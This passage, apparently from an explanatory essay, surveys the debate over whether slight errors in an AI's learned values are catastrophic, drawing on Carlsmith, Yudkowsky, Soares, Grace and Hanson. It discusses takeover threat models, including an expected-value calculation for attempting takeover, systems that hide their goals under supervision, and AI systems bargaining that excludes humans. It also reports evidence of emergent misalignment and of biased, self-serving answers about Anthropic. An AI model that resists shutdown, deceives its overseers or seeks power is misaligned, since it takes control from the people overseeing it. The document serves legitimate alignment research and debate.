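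Commenters on the essay replied that the worry had always been about a system's preferences. One said that getting human values into a model's predictions helps about as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine, since ball bearings were never the main obstacle. Another explained why good preferences might be much harder to train than accurate beliefs. When a system has a false belief about chemistry, reality "bites back" because the system makes bad predictions, and training corrects it. But a system that places no value on human welfare can predict chemistry just as well. Almost any demanding training therefore produces accurate beliefs, while developers have to aim at good preferences directly.

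This explains how a system's understanding could develop faster than its motives, but not whether it has. Developers do try to shape a system's preferences directly, by rewarding behaviour that people like, and training corrects bad preferences whenever they show up in rated behaviour. One commenter also doubted that understanding and motives were clearly distinct in GPT-4, which is useful because, for such a model, predicting what people want is nearly the same as doing it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises well, though he says smarter systems may still be hard to align.

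Vojta Kovarik, who had at first thought that Barnett misrepresented MIRI, offered a more precise version of the worry. He accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but thought the difficulty was making powerful systems care *robustly*, meaning that they have no competing goals, care in the intended way in new situations, and continue to do so under far more optimisation pressure. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make a model that users cannot talk out of its rules, without extra filters.

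Optimisation pressure is the hardest of these problems for Barnett's argument. A language model asked to value each outcome is effectively a reward model. Reward models are also built from language models trained on a great deal of text about what people value, yet strong selection for high scores finds answers that they badly overrate. Agreement with an average person on ordinary questions limits a model's typical error, but its worst error could still be large. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since in the old stories a machine only had to capture judgements that people already make. He may be right about the history, but a machine that searched through billions of plans would test that judgement much harder than people do.

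### Refusing an action and choosing a future

Carlsmith tries to avoid needing that much accuracy. For the sake of argument, he grants the fragility thesis for long-term goals that a system optimises extremely hard, and he thinks current methods are unlikely to get such goals exactly right. He notes exceptions to the thesis, such as values that mainly concern avoiding suffering and values that give some weight to how things go by others' standards.

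Carlsmith concludes that nobody should use current methods to build what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign*, a system that people trust to optimise the whole future without accepting correction. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people, because control is useful for almost any long-term goal. He wants developers to aim for something closer to a *corrigible* system, one that follows instructions and does not resist when people shut it down or change its values.

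The safety of such a system depends more on which actions it refuses than on which future it prefers. Carlsmith compares it to a person with a firm rule against lying. Such a person refuses to lie even if telling the truth now will lead to five lies later, whereas someone who wanted to minimise the number of lies would lie now. Similarly, a corrigible system would refuse to resist shutdown because of what that action is, without calculating how much resistance will occur in the long run.

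A concept that a system uses to refuse actions works as a filter, and Carlsmith thinks a filter doesn't need to be as accurate as a target, which the system tries to maximize. Image classifiers, for example, recognize cats well enough to be useful, even in photographs unlike their training data, although a search can find pictures that fool them and would not fool a person. Producing the most cat-like picture possible requires a much more accurate concept of a cat. When Carlsmith asked current AI systems for such a picture, they produced quite reasonable cats. But he leans towards a stricter test, a direct search for the image a network rates highest, because asking for that image may not reveal it, just as people don't necessarily know which food would taste best to them.

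People's filters also commonly differ in small ways. Suppose Bob and Sally both care strongly about honesty but would disagree about some far-fetched cases. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the difference makes you less sure about Bob, but it is no reason to expect him to lie. Schmonesty might likewise match honesty in every case a system encounters.

Even if a system did look for the most schmonest action, the result might be peculiar without being dangerous. A system that aims to bring about some future has a reason to seize power, whatever that future is, but a system that aims for its present action to have a certain property usually doesn't. Carlsmith says that nobody has yet made a good case for a "fragility of corrigibility", meaning that a slight change in how a safe system makes decisions would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking, even if the changed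 system behaved identically in training. He is open to such an argument.

### Harmful routes that the refusals miss

Carlsmith accepts that many useful systems will still have to pursue goals over months or years. This leads to the difficulty he takes most seriously, which the literature calls the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. If a system has a strong goal and refuses certain ways of reaching it, it will look for the next best way, which may be just as harmful. For example, a system that refuses to lie might find a way to take over the world that does not count as lying. Because the system searches for such options, it matters exactly what counts as lying.

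In an invented example, a system is told to make money honestly and filters its plans with schmonesty. One plan in ten is dishonest. Schmonesty accepts every honest plan and rejects 99% of the dishonest ones, so about 0.1% of the plans it accepts are dishonest. Profits follow a normal distribution, and the system chooses the most profitable plan that passes. The table gives the chance that this plan is dishonest, first if dishonesty doesn't affect profit, and then if dishonest plans earn two standard deviations more on average.

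| Accepted plans compared | Dishonesty brings no advantage | Dishonest plans earn more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 84% |

The comparison with image classifiers fits the middle column. Nobody chooses ordinary cat photographs to fool a classifier, so its rare mistakes stay rare. In the last column, the system's search for profit leads it to dishonest plans that its filter misses, even though it never tries to get around the filter. With a better version of schmonesty that missed only one dishonest plan in a thousand, the 84% would fall to 24%.

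In a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that such errors are bad when a concept only restrains some other goal, as schmonesty restrains profit-seeking here. He sees more hope in a system that pursues profit only because it is following instructions. If its concept of following instructions broke down in a strange situation, its pursuit of profit might break down too, making the system less useful rather than more dangerous.

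Another problem is how strongly a system should refuse to lie. A system that dislikes lying may still decide that one lie is worth it when the stakes are high. Developers could make the refusal absolute, but Carlsmith thinks this is a bad idea, for reasons familiar from absolute rules in human ethics. Too strong an aversion would also make the system so cautious about breaking the rule that it became much less useful. So the aversion must have a limit, and developers have to get its strength about right. A system might also come to understand the world differently, as physicists did when they moved from Newtonian to quantum mechanics, and find that its old concept of lying no longer applies in the same way.

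Some readers thought these concessions went too far. One commenter on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* objected that corrigibility was originally supposed to be free of the nearest-unblocked problem, whereas in this version the system's planning works against its own constraints. The commenter expected ordinary training to produce only an outer shell of rules around a planner that would still treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing its task.

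The same commenter would prefer to aim the planning itself at keeping the user in control. A system with roughly this goal might notice flaws in the goal and try to correct them, since they could reduce the user's control. Small errors would then shrink over time, the opposite of what the fragility thesis predicts for long-term goals. But the commenter was not sure this would work, and developers would still have to get the goal roughly right first.

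Refusals are only part of Carlsmith's argument. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from "at least one drive would benefit from taking over" to "the system will try to take over". Whether a system tries also depends on how content it is with its other options, how much it dislikes the act itself and how much it would lose by failing. Suppose that, compared with behaving well, success would be worth 10 more to the system and failure 20 less, and that its aversion to the act subtracts 5 whether or not it succeeds. It will try only if it puts its chance of success above 83%. People can lower that chance by limiting what the system can do. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system so dominant that it has almost nothing to lose by attempting takeover, which makes even a weak motive enough. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with less powerful systems, which he hopes will help researchers make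 later ones safe.

### The first dangerous situation

Developers cannot safely give a system a real chance to take over just to test whether it would refuse. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith therefore divides the problem into steps. Developers first have to get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no opportunity for serious harm. They must also make sure it is not faking good behaviour, since that would make their evidence about its later behaviour unreliable. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try that matters. The instructions must also rule out the harms that people care about.

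Yudkowsky and Soares think the move to dangerous inputs will take a system very far from its training. They accept that current systems may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike those in training, but argue that a superintelligent system would meet them constantly because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but avoidable. Developers could make a system more capable while it has no way to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. The system would then not become more intelligent and face new situations at the same time.

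This precaution works less well if the system's motives make it behave well only under supervision. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, a system that cares only about reward will behave well while it cannot escape control, so its good behaviour then reveals little about what it will do afterwards. Carlsmith is very worried about systems that deliberately conceal their goals, and he says his argument gives no extra reason for comfort about them. He also grants that strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict even when the system conceals nothing.

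Success would raise further questions, because AI may change the world so much that people have to decide again what their concepts cover. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith notes that AI systems might need to extend concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" to that world, and that people will probably want AI help in extending their own concepts. Schmonesty and honesty could differ for the first time in these new cases.

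He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems to refuse power if their motives are strange, and he wants researchers to use less powerful systems to find an alternative. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Whether errors in training stay small

Much of this dispute is about how AI systems generalise, which researchers can study directly in current models. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count the bad cases and ignore the good ones. If a chatbot that behaves strangely is evidence that alignment is hard, then the many chatbots that behave well with new users and new requests must be evidence that it is easier. Users ask an assistant for far more kinds of things than its developers could include in training, and it mostly copes. One reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have predicted otherwise,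 so good behaviour at this stage is only weak evidence against their view. If so, the bad cases so far should not count for much in its favour either.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) is the best-known evidence that an error in one area can spread to others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they further trained well-behaved language models only on examples of an assistant responding with code that contains security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise worrying answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It was most pronounced in GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model for writing code.

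In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so the extra training alone was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not change either, so the flaws in the code cannot explain the effect by themselves. The effect apparently also depends on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it. An assistant that shows a student a vulnerability is helping, unlike one that slips a vulnerability into a user's program. The models that changed may have learned something like "be the kind of assistant that does this", which would affect their answers on every other subject.

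If this explanation is right, it partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that narrow training changed behaviour well outside the trained task. But the change followed the human distinction between teaching and betrayal, so the models seem to organise their behaviour around broadly human concepts. The effects of training on good examples might generalise through the same concepts, as Barnett would expect. The experiment is weaker evidence about slight errors, because hiding security flaws from the user is a clear betrayal, not a borderline case of helpfulness.

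Carlsmith observed in 2025 that when current systems have sought power or deceived people, they have mostly done it for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying in operation. He had not seen a worrying case of a system going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, but he added that this could change fast.

Borderline failures of honesty look much milder. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, a researcher describes a failure he calls *value leakage*. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not if they mentioned OpenAI or Google. Each estimate might look reasonable by itself, so a user would have to ask again and mention a different company to discover the bias. The researcher regards today's helpful chatbots as a success for alignment,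 but he thinks current alignment is nowhere near reliable enough for systems that will make decisions with much higher stakes.

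## Two people whose values differ slightly

The theoretical argument for fragility applies to any two similar sets of values, including those of two people. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith draws the uncomfortable conclusion that if slight differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, each of us should fear a future optimised by almost anyone else.

Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever or living in an experience machine, both of which are Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky thinks a future built on such values would be worth almost nothing. If these friends kept their views after reflection and had enough power, they would be as bad by his values as a machine that makes paperclips. Many people are also partly selfish, and two complete egoists would each think the universe was wasted if the other controlled it.

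The same distrust could extend to one's own future self. A book, a new love or a bout of indigestion can slightly change what someone values, so a person who followed the argument to its end would have to seize control of the future at once, before their values changed. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and makes clear that Yudkowsky does too. Carlsmith would give up a lot to get experience machines rather than paperclips, and he expects that a great many people would create something far better than paperclips if they ruled the universe. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain what protects people from each other's values, and why it would not also protect them from an AI system's.

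### A hedonist and a believer in satisfied preferences

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith mentions two similar views about what makes a life go well. Suppose Ana, a hedonist, thinks a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, while Ben thinks it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They rarely disagree in practice. Both would treat a toothache, help an unemployed friend find work and fund a hospital before a statue, because people mostly want the same things they enjoy. They might disagree about a dying patient who would rather be in pain than too drowsy to talk to her children, or about whether it matters that people still read a dead novelist's books.

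When Ana searches harder among ordinary options, Ben does not miss out on a larger share of the possible improvement. Suppose that pleasure and satisfied preferences follow a joint normal distribution across these options, with a correlation of 0.9. If Ana picks the best option by her own standard, Ben gets on average 90% of the improvement he would have got by choosing for himself, whether she picks from a thousand options or a million.

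The trouble starts when technology makes new kinds of options possible. Ana could fill the universe with matter that feels intense pleasure and wants nothing. Ben could fill it with minds that feel nothing but have strong desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for seven to be a prime number. With invented values, their choices might look like this:

| Use of all resources | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
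|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human lives | 1 | 1 |
| Matter that only feels pleasure | 1,000 | 0 |
| Minds with satisfied desires and no feelings | 0 | 1,000 |
| Minds that greatly enjoy getting what they want | 900 | 900 |

While only ordinary lives are possible, Ana and Ben have nothing to argue about. Once all four options exist, each has an ideal future that is worthless to the other, even though one option would give them both 90% of the value of their ideal. A maximiser rejects that option because its own ideal scores 100 units higher by its own standard, and it gives no weight to the 900 units the other person loses.

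The result also depends on seemingly minor details. If the matter in Ana's future wants its pleasure to continue, Ben will count that as a satisfied desire and place some value on her future. If Ben cares only about the preferences of people who already exist, he has no reason to create minds with desires that are easy to satisfy. His ideal future then contains people living as they choose, and Ana would probably consider many of those lives pleasant.

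Carlsmith's own example is a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who only wants to prevent suffering. They may think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging community, but the classical utilitarian aims for a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarian for an empty one. The classical utilitarian has mostly more to lose from this difference, because an empty universe contains no happiness, while a universe of pure bliss contains no suffering for the negative utilitarian to object to. Carlsmith notes that people who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from most other values, since they would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

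He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end on opposite sides of it. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity, but Alexander suggests that utilitarianism taken to extremes would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality taken to extremes would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

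### Whether reflection would bring them together

Ana and Ben might come to agree if they thought for long enough. Ben might decide that desires nobody feels do not matter, or Ana might decide that pleasure is worth little to someone who never wanted it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls the claim that most people would converge in this way a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Nobody has shown that the bodies, genes and many habits of thought people share are enough to make their values converge.

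Yudkowsky's own view that reality corrects false beliefs but not values makes convergence harder to defend. Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to have minds made of tangled parts, and expects these systems' final goals to depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem much the same. In an example he credits to Carl Shulman, even people who agree that only pleasure matters might settle on slightly different ideas of the best pleasure and fill the universe with rival versions of it.

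Carlsmith sounded more hopeful later in 2024, in *Value fragility and AI takeover*. He guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also would not be surprised if other people's ideal futures were "pretty great" by his own standards after reflection. He offers this as an intuition, without arguing for it in depth. If he is right because reflection corrects small differences, reflection might also correct an AI system that starts with nearly human values, but it would not correct one that starts with quite different values.

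### Human values as a region

Grace argues that if people would still disagree after any amount of reflection, human values cover a region of possible values rather than a single point. Letting an AI system with values inside that region decide the long-run future should be no worse for you, on average, than letting another person decide it. Even one person might end up with any of several sets of values, depending on how they happened to reflect, so a slightly misaligned system could have values you might have reached yourself.

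An AI system with exactly Ana's values is no better or worse for Ben than Ana is, however fragile value is. Because this holds even if Ana's ideal future is worth nothing to Ben, it offers him only relative comfort.

People also rarely have to choose between an AI system controlling everything and another person controlling everything. If neither did, Ben could expect to keep some share of the future. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an equal division among eight billion people would give each person about a dozen. Losing that share would be a disaster for someone whose plans need only one star. Grace accepts that this kind of loss is possible if your values would produce a vastly better future than another person's and you had expected to get a small part of the future. She doubts that both conditions hold, and adds that if they do, people have more general problems to worry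 about than AI.

Grace suggests that people, like trained systems, learn their values partly from examples, so errors in training might be about as large as the differences between people. Even errors of that size could put a system outside the region, because they need not concern the same things people disagree about. People disagree a great deal about how much pleasure matters and hardly at all about whether a happy person is better than a picture of one. An error about pleasure as large as a typical difference between people would leave the system well inside the region, while an equally large error about pictures could put it far outside.

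Grace also describes a larger region of values that are not typically human but that still lead to acceptable behavior under the right incentives. Most people who are unusually cruel do little harm because harming others would not benefit them. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable beings, who have less to fear from punishment.

### Values that need few resources

Some values conflict much less than Ana's and Ben's. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be perfectly happy in a universe run by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would not be happy in a universe run by that person. More generally, an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%.

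Such an agent can do well even if a much greedier one is in charge, as long as the greedy one cares about it slightly. Suppose Ben's satisfaction is x/(x + c), where x is his share of all resources and c is set so that a millionth of them would give him 99% of what he wants. Ana still values pleasure in proportion to the resources she puts into it, but she also gives some weight to how things go by Ben's standards. Even if she cares only a millionth as much about satisfying Ben completely as about filling the universe with pleasure, her best plan is to give him about one part in eleven million of the resources, which is enough to give him about 90% of what he wants.

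This works because Ben is easy to please. If he wanted as many resources as possible and no option suited them both, Ana would give him nothing at the same level of concern, because she would value each unit more if she kept it. With the fourth option in the table, Ana would choose the minds that enjoy getting what they want if she cared more than a ninth as much about Ben's values as about her own.

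Carlsmith calls this sort of concern "niceness" and thinks some people's values plausibly include it. He adds that a nice agent must know how to help and must not mix its own values into the help. For example, Ana might tell herself that Ben really wants pleasure, and give him that. One commenter pointed out that people can disagree about what it would mean to satisfy someone's values in situations unlike any that person has met. Ana's concept of what is good for Ben is also learned, and it too may be slightly wrong. Being easily satisfied in most respects also would not stop a system from expanding if at least one of its motives is open-ended, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

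### Sharing power among many agents

People have never agreed on a single set of values. They live together partly because nobody has had the power to impose one, and Carlsmith observes that they have arranged this deliberately, for example through checks and balances. He suggests that AI alignment may therefore be less about values than about the balance of power. Much of the horror in the thought experiments comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe.

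Having many powerful agents is not enough by itself, though. If one AI system wants staples, another thumbtacks and a third paperclips, they may trade peacefully and still fill the universe with office supplies. More variety also adds little to the chance that one of the systems shares your values if very few possible sets of values match yours and developers' attempts to produce a match are inaccurate.

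A deal between agents can leave out what everyone else values. Ana and Ben each get 500 units of value if they split the resources equally, and 900 if they agree to create minds that have easy desires and enjoy satisfying them. But suppose Carla thinks that a life goes well only if the person achieves something difficult. These minds never do, so the deal has no value to her.

Carlsmith looks for reasons why competition might still make values less fragile. Perhaps agents that check each other can get most of what they want but not the last few per cent, and only the pursuit of those last few per cent ruins the result for others. He has trouble finding a convincing example of this. He also considers whether agents that keep "rubbing up against each other" might produce something healthier than agents that each optimise their own territory, but he does not see why this would make the future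 better for someone whose values have no power.

In a comment on *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Owen Cotton-Barratt concludes that value is "just kind of fragile", and that it helps a lot to have several attempts at getting it right. He argues that when many agents have to deal with each other, everyone wants the others to behave well and rewards those who do. With several minds, one is also more likely to notice something important that the others have missed. His argument assumes that the agents still need each other's cooperation.

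Barnett gives the example of an entirely selfish person. The rest of humanity is billions of times more powerful than he is and has quite different values, but it usually leaves him alone with a small share of the world's resources. Barnett hopes that misaligned AI systems would treat people the same way. The selfish person keeps some power of his own, so his situation is more favourable than the one Carlsmith has in mind. His safety also depends on laws, moral norms and respect for other people. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to strike bargains with each other that leave humans out, because humans would have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves.

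Respect for autonomy could solve this problem if agents valued it for its own sake. Another commenter described a world in which each agent optimises its own part of the future as hard as it likes, but wants others to control theirs and may even help them defend it. Even if these agents' other values differed greatly, one agent's optimisation would not destroy what the others valued. The commenter was unsure whether most agents would still respect autonomy after reflection. A slight mistake about who deserves autonomy could also exclude someone completely.

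Trust affects whether agents share power. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal chances of winning a fight for control, and the winner takes everything. Fighting is worth 500 units to Ana on average, while their deal is worth 900 if Ben keeps it and nothing if he breaks it. She should accept the deal only if she thinks there is more than a 56% chance that he will keep it. Carlsmith thinks believable promises to share power could give AI systems less reason to seize it, because a system that expects a human future to be worthless has little to lose by trying.

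One reader of *An even deeper atheism* objects to the idea that every powerful newcomer with different values makes your situation worse. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for you, because every birth reduces your share of power. Yet few people would rather live among 800 million others than eight billion. The reader grants that the comparison fails if AI systems are warlike or band together against humans.

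### Changed descendants

Robin Hanson objects that the argument for fragility would apply to our descendants as well as to AI systems. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, published in September 2025, he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that we can learn little from an AI system's training about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson argues that culture and natural selection will also change our descendants in ways we cannot predict. If such changes make AI systems worthless and deadly, they should do the same to any descendants who differ from us. By the same reasoning, one could divide future people into a small "us" and a much larger "them", and conclude that "they" will kill "us" because nobody can predict what they will want.

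Some people told Hanson that AI systems will change faster or that human desires are less flexible. He answers that culture also changes quickly and can greatly alter what people want. He doesn't see why clock time should count, because he thinks what matters is how much the beings involved experience along the way. He also doubts three premises of the argument: happiness may be common among minds, past training may allow some prediction, and people may be able to keep rewarding good behaviour for a long time instead of losing all influence early on.

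Yudkowsky replied in a comment with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but not every change to a working design breaks it. An engineer who understands the engine can improve it, while random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. He wrote that good things will last "by the will of fun-loving sentients to make other fun-loving sentients".

This answers the objection that the argument implies all change is bad, since descendants can differ greatly from us and still be good if people who care about the right things guide the changes. The answer does not cover descendants whose values drift without guidance. If drift destroys 5% of the remaining value, by our standards, in each generation, less than 8% is left after fifty generations. Yudkowsky's analogy is consistent with this part of Hanson's conclusion.

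The analogy also makes guidance look easier than it is. Engineers can test an engine by running it, and they agree on what counts as working. But a generation whose values have drifted will judge further changes by its new values, just as a mind without boredom sees no reason to add it. Each generation might believe it was improving the design while moving further from what its ancestors cared about. One of Hanson's readers replied that human societies tend to change in ways their earlier members would have endorsed on reflection, whereas the goals of a trained superintelligence would be random. That difference would be important, but the reply assumes that people converge and that training works like random changes to a blueprint.

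Training has something in common with engineering, because developers choose which behaviour to reward, but it also has something in common with drift. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether knowledgeable changes were more feasible for human descendants than for AI systems. The answer depends partly on how well people can predict the side effects of training.

Two readers commenting on a January 2026 copy of Hanson's essay disagreed about how predictable evolution's apparent mistakes were. Falk Lieder argued that they were predictable because an animal with limited abilities needs simple detectors for useful things such as sugar, and these detectors will respond to anything new that has the same few features. If so, developers could predict similar errors in AI systems and keep the systems away from the inputs that cause them. Erich Grunewald thought this might explain ice cream but not peacocks'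 tails, poetry, chess or monasteries. He suggested that developers could use the theory to predict that a system's values will go wrong somewhere, but not where.
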